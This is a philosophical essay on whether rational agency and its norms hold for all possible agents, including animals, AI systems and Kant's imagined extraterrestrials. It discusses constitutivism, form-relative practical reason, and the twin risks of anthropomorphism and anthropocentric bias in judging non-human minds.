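# Is Intelligent Agency Universal or Specific to Human-Like Agents? Judging Artificial and Extraterrestrial Minds

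## The question and the main answers

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is a being that has it. Philosophers have mostly studied agency in human beings, whose agency hardly anyone doubts. They disagree about how far their findings extend to other animals, machines and any intelligent life elsewhere. Some hold that one account of rational agency covers every possible agent. Others think that existing accounts describe human beings, and that a different kind of reasoning creature would need a different account.

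Suppose four very different problem-solvers each succeed. A woman without her key climbs into her house through the kitchen window. An octopus opens a jar and eats the crab inside. A chess program, one move from defeat, finds a sacrifice that forces a draw. On a distant planet, a creature with no limbs or voice stops a leak in its shelter by altering the magnetic field around it. Most people would call all four intelligent, but it is harder to say what they have in common. They don't share a body plan, the program has no body, and only the woman could explain her actions in a language we know. If something makes all four intelligent agents, it has to be fairly abstract, such as the pursuit of a goal. This raises the question of whether something so abstract settles how any of them ought to act, or would help us recognise the fourth if we met it.

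### Three questions in one

People who ask whether agency is universal often treat three questions as one: what an agent is, which ends or norms come with being one, and what evidence we use to recognise one. The answer to one question can hold for all agents while the answer to another holds only for some. Luca Ferrero, in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency* (2022), compares a dog that is chasing you with a human being who is chasing you. Both are doing something, and it would be a mistake to dodge either as you would a flying ball. But we can ask the human being to justify the chase, and hold her responsible if she has no good reason for it, while it makes no sense to ask the dog. So the same definition of an agent fits both, even though only the human being has a duty to answer for what she does.

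Even if the same norm applies to every agent, the evidence that an agent meets it can vary. Suppose every agent ought to take effective means to its ends. To find out whether the woman at the window does this, we can ask her what she wanted. With the octopus, we would have to move the jar and see whether the octopus follows it. With the magnetic creature, we might not even know which of the changes around it were actions and which were processes like digestion. So we could have a good argument about what agents are, or what they ought to do, and still have no idea how to recognize one.

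### What the words mean

In this report, an agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals rather than merely being moved. Suppose a gust of wind knocks a man over and he gets up. His getting up has the marks that Ferrero finds in goal-directed movement: he tries another way if the first attempt fails, and he stops once he is standing. The same distinction applies to much simpler things. Joyce Chai and Peter Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, contrast a sponge larva, which swims toward light and finds a place to anchor on a reef, with a grain of sand in the current. The two may follow similar paths, but only the larva uses what it detects to get somewhere.

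Philosophers disagree about what more an agent needs, and so about which beings are agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard theory, on which an agent is a being whose beliefs, desires and intentions cause its movements in the right way. Donald Davidson, whose work laid the ground for that theory, thought that such attitudes require language, which rules out the octopus. Daniel Dennett thought that we may attribute mental states to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. We may therefore say that the chess program wants to capture the queen if supposing so improves our predictions of its moves. Barandiaran and colleagues, in a 2009 account that the encyclopedia also covers, require a system that regulates its own exchanges with its surroundings and keeps itself in existence through its metabolism. Bacteria meet this test as minimal agents,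 but present machines do not. The woman is an agent on all three of these views, the octopus on Dennett's and Barandiaran's, and the chess program only on Dennett's. Whether the magnetic creature is an agent depends on facts we do not have, such as whether it has a language and whether it metabolises.

Rational agency is narrower. It means acting on considerations that the agent takes to count for or against the action, as when someone leaves her umbrella at home because it is heavy and the forecast is dry. Philosophers disagree about how much this "taking" requires. Ferrero allows that the dog may have reasons for its chase but denies that it is aware of them as reasons. Okrent, in *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, requires less. When a hunting lion sees a buffalo upwind of her and crouches in the grass, what she wants and what she perceives together explain the crouching.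 For Okrent, that is enough for her to be acting for a reason, even if she doesn't notice that she has one.

Instrumental reason is the choice of means to ends one already has. A traveller can work out that she should set off at eight to catch a train at half past eight without considering whether the journey is worth making. A telos, by contrast, is the end or characteristic way of living that determines whether a thing of a given kind is doing well or badly. The heart's telos is to pump blood, so a heart that fails to pump is a bad heart, whatever anyone wants from it.

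A telos also differs from a goal that an agent has at a given moment. A sleeping lion is not pursuing any buffalo, but she still belongs to a kind that lives by eating meat, and a lion that keeps failing at this will die, as Okrent points out. A chess program can lose a thousand games without being harmed. Its goal came from outside, as Chai and Railton say of the goals of most present AI agents, though they add that agency doesn't require this. Whether the program has a telos of its own, beyond its builders' purposes, is much less clear than whether it has a goal.

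The remaining term, constitutive norm, means a standard that a thing must be answerable to in order to count as the kind of thing it is. A chess player who slides her bishop along a row breaks a rule, but a child who pushes a bishop around the carpet as a boat does not, because only the player is making a chess move, and chess moves are subject to the rules of chess. Some philosophers think that action is like this too. Ferrero observes that we hold doings, but not mere happenings, to standards of success. The stronger claim is that something subject to no such standard would not be acting at all. If so, what an agent is settles part of what it ought to do, though that part might be no more than taking the means to its ends.

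### Four answers

Full universalism is the view that the same norms bind every rational agent, and that some of these norms are not instrumental. Kant, its best-known defender, thought that any being able to act on its idea of a law is bound by the moral law, whether or not it is human. The view appeals to people because cruelty seems wrong even when the one who inflicts it evolved on another planet. It would also let us offer reasons to agents whose wants we do not share.

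According to thin universalism, all agents share only instrumental reason and what follows from it, and they may have any ends. The view appeals largely because one can hold it while knowing almost nothing about the minds in question. It also fits the chess program, whose play we can predict without assuming it has any good purpose.

Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson defend the form-relative view, on which what counts as sound practical reasoning depends on the reasoning creature's form of life. A form of life is what a living thing is, such as a cat or a human, and it provides the standard by which we judge that thing's parts and powers sound or defective. Poor night vision, for example, is a defect in a cat but not in a human. It would be a little surprising if reason were the only power of an animal to which no such standard applied.

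The profile view treats agency as a set of separable capacities that come in degrees, with no single model or ranking. Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* rates goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and acting for reasons separately, so there may be no answer to which of two systems has more agency. This suits people who compare animals and machines, since simply knowing whether an octopus is an agent would be of little use to them.

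Full universalists, thin universalists and defenders of the form-relative view can all accept that an agent ought to take the means to its ends. They disagree about whether any further requirements apply, and to which agents. The profile view is mainly an account of what agency consists in, and a thin universalist could adopt it fairly easily. A Kantian would probably find it harder to accept, because so much in Kant depends on the single capacity to act on principles.

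### Two opposite mistakes

Anthropomorphism is the mistake of crediting something with a human capacity because it resembles humans on the surface. Some scientists use the word more neutrally. Lisa Williams and her colleagues apply it to any attribution of human-like capacities to non-human things, and find the practice both useful and risky in comparative research. People make the mistake very easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Heider and Simmel from 1944 for our tendency to explain the movements of mere animated objects by attributing desires and beliefs to them.

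Anthropocentric bias is the reverse, denying a capacity to something because it does not have or show that capacity in the human way. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2024) restrict the term to cases where the person applying the human standard has no adequate justification for doing so. Davidson, for example, denied beliefs to the octopus, but he had an argument that belief requires language. Anyone who disagrees has to find the fault in that argument, and pointing out that only humans pass his test is not enough.

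Trying to correct one of these mistakes can make the other worse. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a system that answers addition problems from an enormous table of memorised sums. It cannot add, because it cannot handle a sum that is missing from the table. A researcher fooled by such a table might decide to credit addition only to systems that add the way people do. She would then also reject a network that had learned a fully general method of addition that differs from ours and may well be better. If she relented and accepted any system that answered her questions correctly, the table could fool her again. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that much of the anthropocentric bias among machine-learning researchers began as a reasonable wish to avoid anthropomorphism. The same thing happens with animals. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined "anthropodenial" for the blanket rejection of animals'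 inner experiences, and OpenMind's *After Anthropomorphism* warns that people who try too hard to avoid projecting emotions can fall into it.

A more general version of this difficulty goes back to Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). Block called a theory of mind liberal if it ascribes mental properties to things that lack them, and chauvinist if it withholds them from things that have them. His main target was functionalism, roughly the theory that a mental state is defined by its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. Functionalists must say what counts as an input or output. If inputs are light falling on eyes and outputs are movements of arms and legs, the theory excludes a snake-like creature with a mind, or one that communicates by magnetic fields. If inputs and outputs can be of any kind, a rich man who gained control of Bolivia's economy could arrange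 its credits and debits to match the causal structure of his own mind, and the theory would imply that the economy had mental states. Block doubted that any description is specific enough to avoid liberalism and general enough to avoid chauvinism, but he offered this as a challenge to functionalists, not a proof. Liberalism is a broader fault than anthropomorphism, since nobody would mistake an economy for a person, but a definition of agency also has to avoid both liberalism and chauvinism, and avoiding one risks the other.

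### A limited concept or limited evidence

Many existing tests were made for people. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng (2025) question several assumptions in work on language models, including the idea that researchers should evaluate the models on benchmarks originally meant for humans. One may reply that there is little else to go on, because the only undisputed examples of thinking in language are human. Millière and Rathkopf concede that inquiry has to start from the human case, but they resist turning that starting point into a requirement.

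Millière and Rathkopf's answer relies on a distinction between a concept that applies only to humans and a general concept for which we so far have only human evidence. Imagine two people who have only ever seen clocks with gears. One defines a clock as a device that keeps time, and the other defines it as a geared device that keeps time. They agree about every clock they have seen. Then someone hands them a quartz watch with a digital display. The first person learns that clocks can work without gears, but the second can't learn this from the watch, because it doesn't meet his definition of a clock. Millière and Rathkopf make the corresponding point about brains. If the physical make-up of a human competence is part of its definition, then it is logically impossible for a silicon computer to have that competence, and there is nothing for an experiment to find out.

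Limited evidence calls for caution and more cases, whereas a concept limited to humans rules out every non-human candidate before anyone has examined it. Such a limit need not be a mistake. Defenders of the form-relative view deliberately restrict some standards of good reasoning to human beings, but they need to argue for the restriction. A general concept can also change as new cases arrive. Block thought that a psychology covering the organisms of many worlds might need a family of belief-like concepts, whose shape would depend partly on which organisms we discovered first. He also allowed that no such psychology may be possible.

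The eight cases that follow begin with Kant's inhabitants of other planets and end with an alien and a robot that behave alike. Each raises the question of what someone claims is true of every agent, and whether the argument supports a claim that general. In each case, if we take that one kind of agent as the model for all the rest, we will miss some minds or credit things with minds merely because they resemble the model.

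## Kant's inhabitants of other planets: norms for every rational being

Immanuel Kant wrote about the inhabitants of other planets early and late in his career, and he seems to have been serious about them. In *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755), a book on how the solar system formed, he declared that most planets certainly had inhabitants and that the rest would eventually have them. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, as Herrero Olivera notes in *Kant y los otros seres racionales* (2021), he said he would bet everything he had on life on at least one of the planets we can see.

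Kant thought that inhabitants of other planets, if they could reason, were subject to the same moral law as we are, though he did not think they were much like us. So he had to separate what belongs to reason from what belongs to human beings, even though human beings were the only example he had.

### Better minds further from the sun

Kant's 1755 book ends by comparing the inhabitants of different planets. He argued that a mind gets its ideas through a body and needs that body to compare and combine them, so coarse and sluggish matter makes thinking slow and muddled. The body's matter must also suit the heat that reaches it, and far from the sun, where there is little heat, only light and elastic material would move easily enough. Kant concluded that the inhabitants of planets think more quickly and clearly the further they live from the sun. He found support in Jupiter's day, which lasts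 about ten hours. A human being there would hardly have time to sleep, let alone dress, eat and work, whereas a nimbler creature could do a full day's work in five hours of light.

Kant placed human intelligence somewhere in the middle. He supposed that creatures on Jupiter or Saturn would look at Isaac Newton much as we look at an ape. He also wondered whether sin exists on other planets, though he admitted this was a digression into fantasy. Perhaps the inhabitants of the outer planets are too wise to sin, and those of the inner planets are not intelligent enough to be responsible for their actions. Earth, and possibly Mars, would then be the only places where creatures are intelligent enough to resist temptation but weak enough to give in to it.

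Kant knew that human beings tend to measure everything by themselves. He retells a joke about the lice on a beggar's head, who believe they are the masterpiece of creation until one of them discovers a nobleman's head and announces that more lice live there. But he still takes the human being as his reference point, because it is the rational creature we know best, and he imagines all the others by adding or subtracting human traits. The people of Saturn, for example, are human beings without the sluggishness. None of his extraterrestrials has a way of thinking that we lack altogether, or cares about something that we could not care about. Kant also applied this scale to people on Earth, remarking that a Greenlander would pass for a Newton on the lowest planets. *Kant's Aliens* (Clark, 2001) argues that his extraterrestrials recall the human groups he treated as less than full inhabitants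 of the Earth.

### A species with nothing to compare

More than forty years later, Kant put extraterrestrials to a different use at the end of his *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), where he tries to state the character of the human species. He first argues that to say what is distinctive of a species, we have to compare it with another species of the same general kind. Human beings are rational beings who live on Earth, so we would have to compare them with rational beings who live elsewhere, and we have never met any. In a passage that Clark quotes, Kant concludes that the problem is quite insoluble.

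Someone who has only ever heard one language, in which the verb comes at the end of the sentence, can't tell whether all languages work that way. We are in the same position with respect to reason. Human reasoners get tired, forget things, worry about what others think of them, and die. Some of these facts might follow from being a reasoner, and others merely from being a primate. Studying more humans won't settle which, because they all share these features.

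Louden's 2014 review of Peter Szendy's *Kant in the Land of Extraterrestrials* points out that Kant had ways of describing our species other than comparing it with inhabitants of other planets. In lectures of 1777–78 he compared human beings of one age with those of another, and in 1784–85 he compared human beings with animals. In the *Anthropology* he also relies on a comparison with animals, describing man as an animal with a capacity for reason who can make himself rational. Such comparisons can show that human beings reason and cats do not, but they can't show which features of our reasoning another reasoner would share.

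Tolley (2022), in *The Concept of Humanity in Kant's Transcendental Philosophy*, finds that hardly any of the features that might set human beings apart do so. Kant also ascribes reason, freedom and moral personality to God, and he allows for thinking animals on other planets. Tolley's most promising candidate is our particular form of sensibility, through which we perceive outer things in space and our own states in time. If that is right, what Kant regards as peculiarly human is mostly how we perceive the world, not how we reason about what to do.

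Clark also describes a draft passage that Kant crossed out. In it, Kant says that experience can teach us what we are, but never what we necessarily ought to be. To learn that, we need to compare ourselves with an ideal of perfect humanity, which we find through reason alone. So on Kant's view, meeting an extraterrestrial might improve our anthropology, but we could not learn our duty from it.

Near the end of the *Anthropology*, Kant imagines rational beings on another planet who can only think aloud, whether awake or asleep, alone or in company. Cohen (2008), in *Kant on Anthropology and Alienology*, calls them "sincere aliens". Kant thought they could not live in peace or respect one another unless they were all as pure as angels.

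Cohen argues that concealment, though it allows deceit, makes social life possible for creatures with our failings. A human guest who finds the dinner dreadful and the hostess dull can thank her and go home, while a sincere alien would tell her what he thought during the meal and then hear what she thought of him. Cohen also explains how Kant could condemn lying and still tolerate politeness. Compliments deceive nobody, because everyone knows how to take them, and a duty not to lie is not a duty to say everything one thinks. She concedes that the aliens might eventually change their etiquette so that nobody minded hearing that he was ugly.

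Kant's creatures have the same intelligence and moral character as we do, but they can only think aloud. This changes much of the advice we would give them. Recommending tact would be pointless, because they cannot keep their thoughts to themselves. An unkind thought, which a human being can keep private, would insult anyone within earshot, and an alien who tried to deceive a neighbour would have to say aloud that he was doing so.

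### One law and different duties

Kant held that rational inhabitants of other planets would be bound by the same moral laws as we are. In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he writes that the command not to lie holds for every rational being, as do all genuine moral laws. His argument begins with what we ordinarily mean by a moral law. If lying were wrong only because human beings resent it, it would become permissible if we stopped resenting it, and nobody who takes the obligation seriously believes that. Kant thinks that a moral law must bind with absolute necessity. If so, it can't rest on a fact that might have been otherwise, such as human nature. It must rest on reason alone, and then it applies to anyone who has reason.

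Kant starts with the concept of a being that can act on its idea of a law, while everything else in nature merely conforms to laws. He treats human beings as one case, rather than studying them and guessing that the people of Saturn are similar. He asks what law such a being would have to follow whatever it happened to want. His answer is the categorical imperative, which tells us to act only on a maxim, or personal policy, that we could also will as a law for everyone. Suppose a man borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in difficulty did this, nobody would believe such promises, so his policy works only because other people don't share it.

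The moral law is a command only for some of the beings it applies to. Kant says that it also holds for a perfectly good will, such as God's, but that "ought" is out of place there because such a will already agrees with the law of its own accord. We can see what reason requires and do something else, so the law comes to us as an imperative. The sinless people of Saturn, if they existed, might, like God, not need imperatives, though in the *Critique of Practical Reason* Kant denied that any creature with needs could become holy. Morality therefore commands only beings with inclinations that may oppose reason. Human beings have such inclinations, and the aliens who think aloud evidently do too.

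Kant says that we need anthropology, the study of human beings, to apply morality to them, and judgment sharpened by experience to recognise the cases that fall under a law. His example of the false promise assumes, among other facts about human beings, that lenders remember what happened last time and can't see into the borrower's mind. Among beings who think aloud, the man could not make a false promise, because the lender would hear that he didn't intend to repay.

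Kant's duty to help others depends on facts of the same kind. He argues that nobody can consistently will a world in which no one helps anyone, since they would sometimes need help themselves. A creature that could not be hurt, hungry or lonely might consistently will such a world. The categorical imperative would still apply to it, but this argument would not give it a duty to help others. Kant does not extend every standard to all rational beings. Louden cites his remark that beauty is valid only for human beings, or more exactly for beings who are both animal and rational, whereas the good is valid for every rational being.

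Kant's argument describes what a moral law would have to be like if there were one, so a person who regards morality as a human institution can resist it by denying that anything binds with absolute necessity. One can also ask where Kant got his concept of a rational being. Tolley reports a long-standing suspicion that his supposedly pure account of the mind came from the empirical psychology of his day. If it did, then Kant's account of reason describes only human beings, and it matters after all that he had only one species to study. Thompson objects more radically that standards of practical reasoning belong to a form of life and not to rational beings as such.

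### Korsgaard: acting as a whole person

Some recent philosophers, called constitutivists, have tried to reach Kant's conclusion, or something near it, without assuming that morality binds anyone. They argue that action has constitutive norms, as chess does. If they are right, any extraterrestrial that acts is subject to these norms, even if it has never heard of morality or thinks it is nonsense.

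Korsgaard (2009), in *Self-constitution*, has the most ambitious version. She asks what makes a movement mine. Korsgaard (2014), in *The Normative Constitution of Agency*, contrasts two answers. The first, which is close to the standard theory of action, is that I am an agent when certain of my mental states cause my movements. The second, which she finds in Kant, is that I make myself an agent by following certain principles.

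Suppose the woman who has lost her key is halfway through her kitchen window when she sees a purse on her neighbour's sill and wants it. If the desire made her arm reach out the way a sneeze jerks the head, the movement would come from something in her rather than from her. For Korsgaard, an action has to come from the person as a whole. A self-conscious creature can notice her desire for the purse and ask whether to act on it. Once she asks, the strength of the desire no longer settles the question. She needs a way of deciding that she can regard as her own, and Korsgaard thinks this must be a principle about which considerations count as reasons for which actions.

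Korsgaard thinks the principle must be general because the alternative, which she calls particularistic willing, is impossible. Suppose the woman takes the purse because she wants it, and thinks that this commits her to nothing on any other occasion, not even tomorrow with an identical purse. If her choice extends no further than this desire at this moment, nothing distinguishes her from the desire. There would be no chooser, only a series of desires. To choose among her desires, she has to will something that covers other cases too, such as taking what she wants whenever nobody is looking. She may revise this policy when she meets an exception, but the revision must also be general.

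This gives us the form of the categorical imperative, but taking what one wants when nobody is looking is also a general policy, so Korsgaard needs a further argument to show that the neighbour's interests count. She argues that reasons are public, meaning that if something is a reason for me, others must be able to share it. Part of her case concerns acting over time, and uses Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. He expects to become more conservative, so he makes his wife promise to hold him to the plan even if he later begs her not to. Korsgaard thinks that he has treated his later self as an enemy and so cannot really make up his mind as one person. To act over time, he must give weight to reasons he will have later. In her view, he stands in much the same relation to other people, so he must give weight to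 their reasons too.

*Practical reason and the unity of agency*, a critical notice of Korsgaard's book, questions whether an agent has to act on a principle of choice and whether Korsgaard can explain bad action. If acting requires following the principles of practical reason, a thief who violates them isn't acting at all, so she can't be acting wrongly. Korsgaard replies that actions can be defective. A house that lets in the rain is still a house, though a bad one, and a bad action is still an action, though it unifies the agent badly. This reply is less convincing because wicked people don't always have divided minds. A thief who has arranged her whole life around stealing may be more unified than an honest but indecisive woman.

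### One body and one continuing life

In an earlier reply to Parfit, *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Korsgaard gave a reason why an agent needs so much unity. Parfit thought that a person's identity consists in physical and psychological connections and matters less than we suppose. Korsgaard argued that we have a practical need to be one person. If the two halves of your brain disagreed about what to do and each sent its own orders to your limbs, you would get nothing done. You would have to settle the conflict because you have only one body to act with. You also have to identify with your future self, because most things worth doing, such as raising a child or learning a trade, take a long time.

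Other rational beings might not have one body or a long life. One creature might have a hundred bodies in constant radio contact. If it wanted both to visit the coast and to stay at home, it could send fifty bodies and keep the rest at home, without deciding which it preferred. Another creature might live for a single afternoon and never start anything it couldn't finish by dusk. Korsgaard partly anticipated such cases. She said that the human body is the unit of action given our present technology, and she discussed Thomas Nagel's "series-persons", who are replicated in new matter every year. She was willing to count such a series as one person because it could carry on a single life. So she does not require one continuous body, though she still seems to require a continuing life.

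Part of her argument still holds in these cases. The creature with a hundred bodies would have to stop one body from dismantling what another had built, so it would need to be consistent wherever its projects overlapped, even if they seldom did. The argument about the purse also applies to the short-lived creature, because it concerns what the creature would do in similar circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever arise.

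Korsgaard uses an agent's relation to its later self to show that reasons are shareable, but the short-lived creature has no later self of any importance. She also appeals to the way people deliberate together, which assumes a creature that lives among others. So while any self-conscious agent seems to need some order among its motives, it is much less clear that every such agent could get from there to morality by Korsgaard's route.

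### Velleman: making sense to oneself

David Velleman, another constitutivist, starts with belief. Beliefs aim at truth, which is why evidence is a reason for believing something and a bribe is not. He thinks that action must also have an aim, which makes some considerations count as reasons for acting, and he proposes that this aim is self-understanding. In *Practical Reflection* (1989) he imagines that you are walking up Fifth Avenue when you suddenly realise that you don't know what you are doing there. You stop. You can still walk, and the desire that sent you out may be as strong as ever, but you won't go on until you know what you are doing.

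Velleman infers that we are inclined to do what we would understand ourselves as doing. A reason for an action is then a consideration in light of which the action would make sense to the person doing it. *How We Get Along* (2009) compares an agent to an improvising actor who plays himself. The actor asks which action would make sense next for someone with his motives and beliefs, and does it. If he is hungry and believes there is soup in the kitchen, he goes to the kitchen.

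The norms we get from this require only that we be intelligible to ourselves, and a man who has devoted his life to revenge may understand himself very well. Velleman accepts that the aim of action does not entail morality, and he calls his position "kinda Kantian". He thinks that people who have to make sense to one another as well as to themselves will gradually adopt shared ways of living, and that these tend to favour morality. That hope applies to social creatures who rely on being understood, but a solitary creature would not be under the same pressure.

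It is also not obvious that every agent wants to understand itself. Velleman distinguishes full-blooded action from merely purposive activity, so he can allow that an octopus opens a jar without wondering why it does so. But the creature that stops a leak with a magnetic field might also be an excellent engineer with no curiosity about itself. Velleman could say that it engages only in purposive activity, but then his norms would not apply to a creature that solves problems we could not.

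### The shmagent

David Enoch raises this difficulty for constitutivism in general in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Suppose Korsgaard is right that nothing counts as an agent unless it aims to constitute itself as one. Someone could reply that he is content to be a shmagent, which is very like an agent but lacks that aim. What he does won't strictly be action, but it will achieve the same results. If he ought to be an agent instead, there must be a reason why, and we can't find that reason in the definition of an agent.

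Enoch compares agency to chess. The aim of checkmate determines which moves are good. But if I am only making a pretty pattern with the pieces, I can agree that I am not playing chess and carry on. The aim of chess gives me a reason to protect my king only if I have some reason to play chess.

Ferrero replied in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009) that agency differs from chess in two ways. I can give up chess for cards or gardening, but whatever I take up instead, I take up as an agent. I can also step back from chess and ask whether it is worth playing, but if I ask whether agency is worthwhile, I am weighing reasons, which is already exercising agency. So the shmagent who asks why he should be an agent is asking a question that only an agent can ask. Velleman makes a similar reply. He thinks that something counts as a reason only in relation to the aim of action, so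 nobody can demand a reason for having that aim from a neutral standpoint.

In *Shmagency Revisited* (2011), Enoch denied that something has authority over us merely because we can't escape it. If I somehow could not stop playing chess, I might still have no reason to care about winning. He also argued that it does not matter whether a shmagent could state the objection without contradicting himself. Perhaps he couldn't, but the objection concerns a gap in the constitutivist's theory, and ordinary agents can point out that gap without pretending to be shmagents.

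Enoch seems right about the second point, since a theory can have a gap whether or not anyone can exploit it. The first is harder to judge, because a constitutivist may say that once we have asked every question we can ask, there is no further authority for the norms to lack. Even if that is right, it does not show that the norms hold for all agents. An extraterrestrial version of Enoch's shmagent would be a real creature that might have evolved without any tendency to unify or understand itself, and it might never ask why it should. The reply from inescapability shows at most that those of us who ask for reasons can't coherently opt out, not that the same norms bind a creature that never asks. Even if we refuse to call the creature an agent, we will still want to know what to expect from it if it builds ships and fortifies its harbours.

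### Thin agency and rich agency

Constitutivists must choose how demanding to make their definition of "agent". If an agent is anything that pursues goals, then the woman, the octopus, the chess program and the magnetic creature are all agents, and so is any shmagent. But very little follows from this definition about how they ought to act. They may share only the norms of instrumental reason, as thin universalists hold. On that view, a poisoner who forgets the poison makes the same kind of mistake as a doctor who forgets the medicine.

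If an agent must instead reflect on its desires, act on general principles and treat reasons as things it can share, then a good deal may follow, perhaps including a duty to leave the purse where it is. But only the woman clearly qualifies as such an agent. Velleman's notion falls somewhere between the two, since it excludes the octopus but includes the man devoted to revenge.

A Kantian can choose the rich notion with little difficulty. Kant claimed that the moral law applies to rational beings, not to everything with a goal, so he could have accepted that the octopus is exempt. "Every rational being" would then be universal in the way that "every mammal" is, covering all the members of a class wherever they live.

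That is a fair reply, but it doesn't tell us who else is in the class. In human beings, reflection and the sharing of reasons go together with language, fairly long lives and heavy dependence on others. Any creature clever enough to build a spacecraft may have to reflect and share reasons too, in which case the rich norms would apply to most of the beings we might ever meet. Or these features may merely happen to go together in us, and a norm for every rational being is in practice a norm for human beings. We can't settle this by looking at human beings, for the reason Kant gave in 1798. We would need an argument that one of the features requires the others. Korsgaard offers such an argument, but it connects self-consciousness with order among one's motives better than it connects either of them with morality.

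### Negarestani: reason without a biological essence

The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani defends a universalism that takes much from Kant but makes reason less fixed and more social. He writes in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II* (2014) that rational agency "is not personal, individual, or necessarily biological". To be human, in his sense, is to be able to take part in giving and asking for reasons, which doesn't require belonging to a particular species or having a particular kind of body.

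Negarestani's argument depends on what it means to make a commitment. If I commit myself to treating everyone in a village fairly, I may find that this requires giving up a privilege I had never thought about. I must then give up the privilege or revise the commitment, and either change may have further unforeseen consequences. Negarestani thinks the same is true of our commitment to humanity. When we follow it through, we have to revise our picture of what a human being is, and he thinks no feature of that picture is safe from revision in advance. He calls this position inhumanism, though he insists that one can reach it only through humanism. Like Kant, he distinguishes between merely conforming to a law and acknowledging one, but he departs from Kant in thinking that reason grew out of social practices and that its norms remain open to correction.

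So Negarestani can count a silicon machine or a creature from another planet as a rational agent whatever it is made of, but how it lives matters. In *Spirit in the Crypt*, Le (2019) explains that Negarestani argues in his later book, *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), that mind requires a community of agents and a public language. Negarestani imagines that we are trying to build an artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as ours, and separates the conditions that any mind must meet from those that merely happen to hold of us. He concludes that the machine should share the first with human beings but differ from them in the second. He is also suspicious of talk about a superintelligence wholly unlike us. People usually suppose that such a machine could revise its values and improve itself, but he argues that these abilities require self-knowledge, which in turn requires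 language and other minds.

The objection is that community and language look like features of the one kind of rational agent we know. A single organism might cover a whole planet and never have met another mind, yet predict the weather, build dams, and change its methods when a dam fails. Negarestani would probably say that it lacks norms, because with nobody to correct it, it can't distinguish between being right and seeming right to itself. But a dam can fall however sure the organism was that it would stand, and the organism can find out why. This may not be enough for everything we call reasoning, and it is certainly not enough for promising or apologising. But unless Negarestani can show that such an organism is impossible, or that its corrections don't amount to thought, he has no good ground for excluding it. Doing so would be chauvinism about minds without a community, even though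 he would have avoided Block's chauvinism about what minds are made of.

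## Rational animals of another kind: reason relative to a form of life

We can imagine a species whose members get their aims from their appetites, are clever at achieving them, and consider nothing else when they decide what to do. One of them borrows a boat and promises to return it by evening. The owner agrees because he expects her to want it again. By evening her plans have changed, and she will never need another favour from him. He can't punish her, and the boat would make a good roof, so she keeps it. Nobody of her kind treats a promise as a reason, except when keeping it is a way to get something else, so she isn't giving in to temptation despite feeling that she ought to return the boat.

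If a human being kept a boat in the same circumstances, most of us would think he had ignored a good reason to return it. It is less clear whether the borrower has ignored one. Kant would say that she has, if she is a rational being at all. Followers of David Hume, who held that reason serves the passions, would say that neither has reasoned badly. Philippa Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001), at least as Thompson interprets it in *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, suggests that the human being has reasoned badly and the borrower has not, because they are different kinds of animal. Similarly, a pace that would be lameness in a hare is healthy in a tortoise.

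### Cats have four legs

This answer relies on a view about how we describe living things. Thompson starts with sentences such as "cats have four legs", which he calls natural-history judgments. This sentence isn't about any particular cat or about most cats, and a cat that has lost a leg doesn't make it false. In *Apprehending Human Form*, he imagines a biologist who discovers a new jellyfish, the umbrella jelly, and writes that its eggs grow into polyps and its polyps into adults. Almost all the eggs die before they become adults. If a sizable share survived, jellyfish would clog the seas within a few generations. Even so, the biologist has correctly described how the umbrella jelly develops.

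Natural-history judgments give us a standard for judging individuals. If cats have four legs and this cat has three, something is wrong with this cat. When the biologist saw her first umbrella jelly, she took it for a deformed member of a familiar species, with stunted tentacles and too many mouths. Then she found a reef full of them and realised that her specimen was healthy. She had been judging it as the wrong kind of animal, and she corrected this without learning anything new about its tentacles.

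What is happening in an organism also depends on its kind. A bacterium reproduces by dividing, but when a human cell divides in much the same way, the division is part of the person's growth or repair. A scientist who saw only the dividing cell couldn't tell which was happening. Conversely, dragonfly and sparrow wings are made very differently, but both are wings, even if the sparrow dies before it ever flies. Thompson compares a form of life to a language. The same sounds may mean different things in two languages, so we can't tell what someone has said until we know which language she is speaking.

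Species also change, which makes their natural histories harder to write. Woodcock (2018), in *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon*, considers an early ancestor of ours with an unusual capacity for sympathy. This ancestor was apparently defective by the standard of its kind at the time, though we count the same trait as healthy in its descendants. Foot's defenders can reply that a natural history is more than a list of what is typical at a given date, so we can revise it to include the new trait. Woodcock accepts that this reply resolves the case of the mutant ancestor, but he thinks it creates other problems for them.

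### From eyesight to practical reason

Foot treats practical reason as a faculty, like sight or memory. In an earlier essay, *The Representation of Life*, Thompson illustrates the idea with a house cat that can't see that a tomato is ripening. The cat's eyes are fine, but a human being with the same eyesight would have a defect. Interest in tomatoes doesn't explain the difference, since a man who hates them is still colour-blind if he can't tell a red one from a green one. We also judge a plant's roots by its kind, and Thompson asks why reason should be different. If it isn't, another species of reasoning animal might have a different standard of irrationality.

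Reason may well differ from eyesight, though the analogy is suggestive. Good eyesight varies between species partly because they need to see different things, but a Martian who adds seven to five and gets thirteen has made a mistake whatever Martians need. The same might be true of a Martian who breaks a promise. Thompson answers this with a distinction from Aristotle, in a 2013 lecture that Whyman discusses in *Dialectical Aristotelianism*. Aristotle thought that theoretical wisdom is the same everywhere, as straightness is, but that practical wisdom resembles health, which is one thing for a man and another for a fish. This explains how arithmetic could be universal while practical reason was not, but it doesn't show that practical reason is like health.

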